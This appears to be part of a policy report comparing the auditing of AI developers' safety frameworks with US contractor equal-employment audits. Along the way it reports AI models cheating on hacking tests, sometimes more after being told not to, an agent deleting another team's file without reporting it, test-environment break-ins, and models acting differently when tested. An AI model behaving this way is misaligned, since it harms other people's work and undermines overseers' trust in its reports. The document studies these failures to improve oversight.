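A compliance audit could miss a change to the safety framework itself. Suppose a framework requires a developer to pause if a model passes a certain test. In the first year, no model passes. In the second, the developer removes the rule in March, and a model passes in June. An auditor who checks conduct against the framework in force at the time will report full compliance in both years.

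To catch this, the auditor would need to compare the versions and find out what the developer knew when it made the change. An amendment made after a worrying internal test result deserves more suspicion than one made before the test. Under California's law, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

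### Which of these gaps are paper compliance?

To prove paper compliance, an investigator would have to show that a commitment was in force, that the company didn't carry it out, and that the failure wasn't simply a mistake. None of these cases meets that standard yet.

| Case | Best description so far | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed wording | Records of how staff read the rule before release |
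| OpenAI's unpublished risk tiers | Possible breach, with evidence missing | Internal assessments of the three releases |
| OpenAI's testing before the Hugging Face attack | Alleged breach of internal policies | The policies, test logs and staff testimony |
| New York employers with no posted audit | Missing evidence | A list of employers that use the software |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Configuration error and model misbehaviour | An independent review of transcripts and staff accounts |
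| The false police tip | Incomplete instructions and slow detection | Records of who monitored the test |
| Anthropic's dropped pause commitment | Openly changed policy | Nothing further, since the change is public |

An error can still reveal a broken commitment. If a developer had promised to monitor every test and nobody was watching this one, the lack of monitoring might not be an accident, even though the configuration mistake was. An investigator would need to know who was responsible for monitoring and whether anyone had warned that it was inadequate.

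METR may be able to answer some of these questions about Anthropic's break-ins. Its agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it.

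## Which findings carry over to AI developers?

Most of the contractor programme's failings could recur in audits of AI developers, because they came from relying on records that the audited firm wrote. Choosing whom to audit is much less of a problem, since there are so few frontier developers. But it's harder to tell whether an audit worked, because safety has no equivalent of the yearly headcount.

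| Finding | Condition it needs | Does it hold for AI developers? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusive reviews changed routines | Reviewers see how staff really work | Only if auditors can interview staff | Carries over, given access |
| Sanctions were weak | Breaking the rule pays more than the penalty costs | Yes, even if every developer is audited | Carries over in changed form |
| Firms with higher goals made more progress | Missing a goal costs nothing | No | Does not carry over |
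| Finding rates were ambiguous | Nobody knows what share of violations audits catch | Yes | Carries over |
| Officials took procedures as proof | A vague rule and no better measure | Yes, for now | Carries over |
| Enforcement depended on the administration | One government controls it | Partly | Carries over in changed form |

### Reviews that change routines

Kalev and Dobbin suggest, but did not test, that the 1970s reviews had lasting effects because officers got firms to replace bad habits. That could work only if officers were able to see a habit and it would otherwise have continued for years.

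AI developers have habits of this kind too. These include whether staff check that a test environment is sealed before a test begins, and whether anyone can delay a release. Such arrangements can outlast any one model. If an auditor had asked an engineer before Anthropic's cybersecurity tests to show how staff confirmed that the internet connection was closed, the auditor would have had a fair chance of finding that it was open.

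In the second of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors would read release checklists and records of concerns that staff had escalated, and interview people in several departments to compare practice with policy. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers, but stay quiet if they fear retaliation or think nothing will change. They add that employees may also stay quiet because they all benefit from a release or a rising share price. A contractor's personnel manager had much less to lose by telling an equal employment auditor frankly how the firm filled its vacancies.

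This finding should therefore carry over to auditors who can question staff and read working records. It gives little support to an audit limited to finished documents, so it matters that the Illinois law does not mention interviews.

### Weak sanctions

Most contractors faced a small expected penalty mainly because they were unlikely to be audited. With a settlement the size of Leggett & Platt's, increasing the chance of an audit from 2% to 100% would have raised the expected annual penalty from about $2,400 to about $122,000, well above the assumed $20,000 cost of fixing the problem.

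More frequent audits can't do the same for AI. Suppose a developer skips a promised test, releases a model a week earlier and earns an extra $5 million. If an auditor comes every year and has a 30% chance of catching the breach, a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $300,000. Even if the auditor were certain to catch it, the developer would be $4 million better off. The state could seek penalties for several violations, but it would need to prove at least five to remove the profit. California's law might have been tougher, but it lost safety and liability provisions after the tech industry lobbied against them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

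Publicity may make up for some of this, as Knight and colleagues think it did for the largest firms in their study of discrimination cases. Some frontier developers employ fewer people than those firms, but few companies get more attention. A developer could lose customers or a government contract over an unfavorable audit report, and the report could help someone who later sues. But this can happen only if people outside the company can read the auditor's findings.

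### Goals that firms set themselves

Leonard found that contractors that set higher goals made more progress, even though almost none met them. The link between higher goals and progress probably doesn't carry over to AI developers. Contractors could set ambitious goals because they weren't penalised merely for missing them, whereas California can penalise developers that break their own frameworks.

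The discouraging finding, that firms had a lot of freedom in defining their own shortfalls, applies even more strongly to AI developers. A contractor could choose how to measure a shortfall, but it still had to compare its workforce with the pool of qualified people outside the firm. Developers have no outside figure for how much risk is acceptable. Homewood and colleagues point out that some developers define acceptable risk by comparison with what competitors have already released, so if one company lowers its standard, the others could end up lowering theirs.

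Vague wording also makes commitments harder to audit. OpenAI's first framework called its risk thresholds "speculative", and Anthropic's said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model. No auditor could find a breach of Anthropic's statement, because the company would comply whether or not it consulted anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with conditional promises, for example that outside experts will review a model if it passes a stated threshold. An auditor could detect a breach of such a promise, so a cautious developer might avoid making one unless a rule requires it.

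### Finding rates

OFCCP's 3% finding rate could have meant that few contractors were guilty or that its audits missed most of those that were. AI testing has a similar problem. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 23 hacking tasks to 22 models under three sets of instructions and examined each of the 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. Two earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of test logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The three audits covered different models and runs, and the 0.3% figure includes failed attempts, so missed cheating may not explain the whole gap. Still, someone who had seen only the 0.3% figure would probably have concluded that cheating hardly mattered.

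Auditors of AI tests can slip 50 transcripts with known cheating into a large batch and count how many the developer's monitors flag, a check that would have been awkward for OFCCP. If the monitors flag 20 of the 50, they catch about 40% of such cases, so 8 genuine findings would suggest about 20 genuine cases. This estimate is useful but rough, because planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, and the true number could therefore be higher.

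### Procedures accepted as proof

AI development has all the conditions under which, in Edelman's account, judges came to accept employers' visible measures as evidence of fair treatment. The law is vague about what developers must do, testers have no common standards, and many of the specialists who will write those standards may also sell the audits.

Companies could then use audits as evidence in court. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit would help a company show that it had taken reasonable care. That is a fair defence if the auditor tried to break the model's safeguards and failed. If the auditor only confirmed that the company had a safety committee and a testing policy, a judge who accepted the report would be doing what Edelman found judges doing in discrimination cases. Homewood and colleagues similarly distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows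 its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework is good enough.

The hacking study shows that a procedure can fall well short of its intended result. The researchers told the models not to cheat, then listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The strictest version cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more after an anti-cheating instruction. A developer could therefore truthfully report that it had forbidden its models to cheat even if they still did.

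The finding carries over because the incentives are the same, but AI regulators can check more easily than civil rights officials could whether a procedure works, so they don't have to accept the procedure alone. An employer might need years to learn whether a grievance system changes who gets promoted, whereas a tester can attack a model's safeguards right away.

### Who is in office

The contractor programme changed direction in 1981 while the executive order stayed the same, and in 2025 a president revoked the order on his own authority. The state AI laws are statutes, so a governor can't revoke them alone. But enforcement could still weaken, because an attorney general decides whether to sue and a legislature sets the budget of the office that receives the reports. Congress could also override the state laws.

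Policy can change quickly even under the same governor. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed two laws, one setting up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and the other creating a state register of AI auditors.

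In November Newsom's administration went further, recommending that the state rather than the companies set baseline safety standards, that outsiders test models throughout training and use, and that officials be able to order an immediate shutdown (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). His last term ends in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what to do with these recommendations.

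Developers also answer to several governments. If one state stops enforcing its law, another state or the European Union may still enforce its own, whereas no other agency audited contractors the way the OFCCP did. This protection against lapses in enforcement would shrink if Congress replaced the state laws with a single federal one.

### Choosing claims, models and dates

About 102,000 establishments had to write affirmative action plans, but Homewood and colleagues counted only 12 companies that had published AI safety frameworks by May 2025. Auditors could visit all 12 every year, so OFCCP's struggle to predict which firms were breaking the rules is mostly irrelevant to auditing AI developers. An auditor still can't check everything inside a developer, so they have to choose which claims to verify, which models to test and when.

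An audit's findings can depend heavily on which models the auditor examines. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that covers 78 models. In one test, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. An auditor who examined only Neon could write an accurate report that gave a misleading picture of Google. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness", and they note that companies also run internal models that no customer sees.

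The date of an audit matters because an AI system can change while its model stays the same. A developer might connect the model to a new tool or relax a filter, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. OFCCP gave contractors 30 days to send their documents, which did little harm to data about the previous year's hiring, but an AI developer could use that time to adjust the system itself. Unannounced checks on random dates would be harder to prepare for, and statistical "signatures" could help an auditor confirm that the model being tested is the one customers are using.

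Auditing every developer would make it harder for researchers to study the effects of audits. Most of the evidence on contractors came from comparing them with firms outside the programme or firms that OFCCP hadn't reviewed. If every developer has an audit every year, there is no unaudited group to compare with, and a dozen companies would be too few for a reliable comparison anyway.

An experiment could compare claims instead. The auditor might tell staff that a randomly chosen half of a report's claims each have a 50% chance of being rechecked and the rest a 5% chance, then quietly recheck all of them. If the first half contained fewer errors, the threat of a recheck would have reduced errors. This would measure general deterrence inside one company, which nobody managed to do across contractors.

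### Counting incidents

Safety researchers have not agreed on a figure to replace the headcount. The obvious candidate is the number of AI incidents. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

The count rose by 55% in the last of those years, but that doesn't show that AI became more dangerous to use. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per use fell by 22%. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) therefore divides incidents by a measure of exposure, as epidemiologists do with cases of a disease, and corrects for the delay between an event and the first report of it. The result depends on which measure of exposure the researcher picks.

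A deeper problem is that the raw counts depend on which events are reported and how editors group them. The AI Incident Database, one of the main sources, includes alleged harms and near misses, and its editors sometimes group closely related events under one title, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains. A database might therefore count eighty escapes from a test environment as eighty incidents or as one, and it might omit them entirely if no journalist heard about them.

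Press coverage focuses on some companies and harms more than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. That may reflect how many people use and write about ChatGPT more than how safe it is. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce a reportable event.

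Companies' own counts have the opposite flaw from press counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that figures such as banned accounts rise when a company spends more on detection. If Anthropic had never searched its transcripts, it might have had no break-ins to disclose. Ranking developers by disclosed incidents would reward the ones that search least. Mandatory reporting could help, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists its proper scope as an unsettled research question.

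Even a perfect count of the worst harms would be nearly useless. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 26% every year, ten years would still pass without one about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a decade without a catastrophe couldn't confidently rule out a risk that high. The models in use at the end of the decade would also have little in common with those at the start.

### Could public tests replace the headcount?

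Test results avoid some of these problems because the tester gives every model the same tasks and doesn't have to wait for harm to occur. Gray Swan's tracker, which has 17 benchmarks, is the best public example so far. The company writes the tasks itself and keeps them private so that developers can't train on them.

One benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary work, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the benchmark's launch, describes a scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Among the 20 models tested, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

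Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The test can therefore distinguish a model that rarely cheats from one that cheats half the time, but it can't reliably rank the models that cheat least.

The ranking of developers also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's at avoiding cheating but were among the best at resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. There is no obvious way to combine these two results into one safety score. A regulator who cared mostly about theft of customer data would rank the developers differently from one who cared mostly about agents exceeding their instructions.

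Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. This is a milder form of the dependence seen in Gujarat, because developers don't pay for the published scores. The arrangement still deserves watching, since developers could buy their private evaluations elsewhere.

The tracker is also a limited measure of whether audits work. Suppose an auditor visits a developer in March, and the developer's next model, released in June, cheats half as often as the one before. The improvement could come from the audit, from a new training method or from the company having practised on similar tests. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. A good score doesn't show whether the company guards its model weights or ran the checks it promised.

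Incident reports and public tests, used together, could still reveal large changes. If a developer's scores improve while reports of serious misbehaviour per user rise, someone should investigate. Neither source can match EEO-1 reports, which gave economists the same measure for tens of thousands of workplaces every year for decades.

### Thirty clean claims out of 300

Without a good outcome measure, an auditor may fall back on checking whether a developer's statements are true. Suppose the auditor randomly picks 30 of the 300 factual claims in a safety report, checks them and finds none false. How many of the 300 could be false?

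If a share *p* of the claims were false, the chance of drawing 30 true ones would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰. The auditor looks for the largest *p* that would still give a clean sample at least 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 9.5%

By the rule of three, if *n* checks find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Here that is 3/30, or 10% of claims. The exact limit is slightly lower, at 27 false claims or 9%, because the auditor checked a tenth of the report's 300 claims.

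An auditor can find no errors in a sample even when more than two dozen of the 300 claims are false. That might be tolerable if the claims were equally important, but some always matter more than others. If only three of the 300 were false, the auditor would have to check 189 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It makes more sense to check every claim that the release decision depended on and to sample the rest.

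The auditor also has to decide how to handle claims too vague to be false. If 10 of the 30 say things like "we take security seriously", the auditor has checked only 20, and the bound rises to about 15%. Unless the auditor reports such claims separately, the vaguest report will get the best result.

All of this assumes that an auditor who checks a false claim will recognise it as false. Suppose the report states that a model had no internet access during a test. The auditor checks the test instructions, finds the same statement, and marks the claim as true. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the instructions did state that the model had no internet access, and they were wrong. This can happen without anyone lying, because whoever wrote the report may have relied on the same mistaken instructions.

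If the check exposes only a share *d* of the false claims, a clean sample limits *p* × *d*, not *p*. The bound becomes roughly 3/(*n* × *d*):

| Share of false claims that the check would expose | Upper bound on false claims after 30 clean checks |
|---|---|
| All | 10% |
| Half | 20% |
| One in five | 50% |
| None | No limit |

In the last case, checking all 300 claims would be no better than checking 30. The auditor would have shown that the developer's documents agree with one another, which is useful to know but doesn't establish that the claims are true.

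To address this, the auditor could check some claims against something other than a document, by rerunning a test, trying the network connection or asking the company that the model supposedly never contacted. If the auditor had time for only ten such checks and all ten claims held up, the bound would be about 26%. That is higher than 10%, but it applies to the claims themselves, provided the direct checks are reliable.

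### Why the comparison might mislead

A sceptic could argue that the contractor programme failed because it had too few staff for the workplaces it covered, and that its record is a poor guide to AI. OFCCP had a few hundred to a couple of thousand staff for some 100,000 workplaces, so it could do little more than review documents. A specialist team that spends months inside one developer is a different kind of institution. On this view, the disappointing results after 2000 are evidence only about thinly staffed audits.

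The sceptic can add that auditing a model differs from auditing a firm. A tester can give a model the same task a thousand times and alter one word, but an officer couldn't rerun a firm's hiring decisions with the applicants' sex changed. The officer was also looking for a pattern across many ordinary decisions, while the AI auditor may be looking for a single failure that has never happened. Even the programme's best finding, that some gains lasted for twenty years, comes from industries where a hiring procedure could stay the same for that long.

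The evidence on contractors is also inconsistent, so someone designing AI audits might learn more from aviation or financial auditing, where the stakes and technical difficulty are closer to those in AI.

The numbers from the contractor studies should not be applied to AI developers. A 34% rise in women's odds of holding a management job can't be used to estimate how an audit would affect a model's safety. The arguments about selection and the chance of an audit don't carry over either, because the number of companies is so different.

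But a larger team doesn't solve the problem of relying on evidence that the audited party wrote. Brundage and colleagues looked at those other industries and found similar failures. Auditors of the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard missed enormous frauds, and regulators relied too much on Boeing's own certification of the 737 MAX. These were well-funded checks on a few large organisations. The comparison with contractors is most useful on this point, because the problem doesn't depend on how many firms there are.

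### What documents are good for

Developers still have reason to write safety documents, and auditors still have reason to read them, because further steps become possible once a company has put something in writing.

First, a document can make a person responsible, as the most consistently successful measures in Kalev and colleagues' study did. If a framework names the executive who must approve a release, that executive can't later say the decision was someone else's. Without the document, an investigator might spend months finding out who was in charge.

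Written promises also matter after something has gone wrong. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the difference between the company's public assurances and what the state says happened, an argument the state couldn't make if the company had promised nothing. Homewood and colleagues note that a review showing that a company knew of a danger and didn't respond might help establish negligence in court. For a large developer, a $1 million penalty is small, but damages after a disaster might be large.

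But a company that expects its records to be used against it may keep fewer of them, as contractors were also tempted to do. AI rules that penalize developers more for a damaging test log than for a missing one would encourage them to discard damaging logs.

Documents can also help governments learn. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, argues that regulating early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. It proposes that companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and that public bodies verify it, so that later rules can build on verified evidence. The proposal depends on that verification. OFCCP learned surprisingly little from decades of affirmative action plans about which contractors discriminated, because it rarely checked the plans against other evidence.

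Above all, an auditor needs documents to run direct tests. A framework with clear thresholds shows a tester which tasks to run and what result would matter. The developer's log records the model version, the tools the model had and the number of attempts it made. Without those details, a tester who gets a different score can't tell whether the developer misreported its result or ran a different test.
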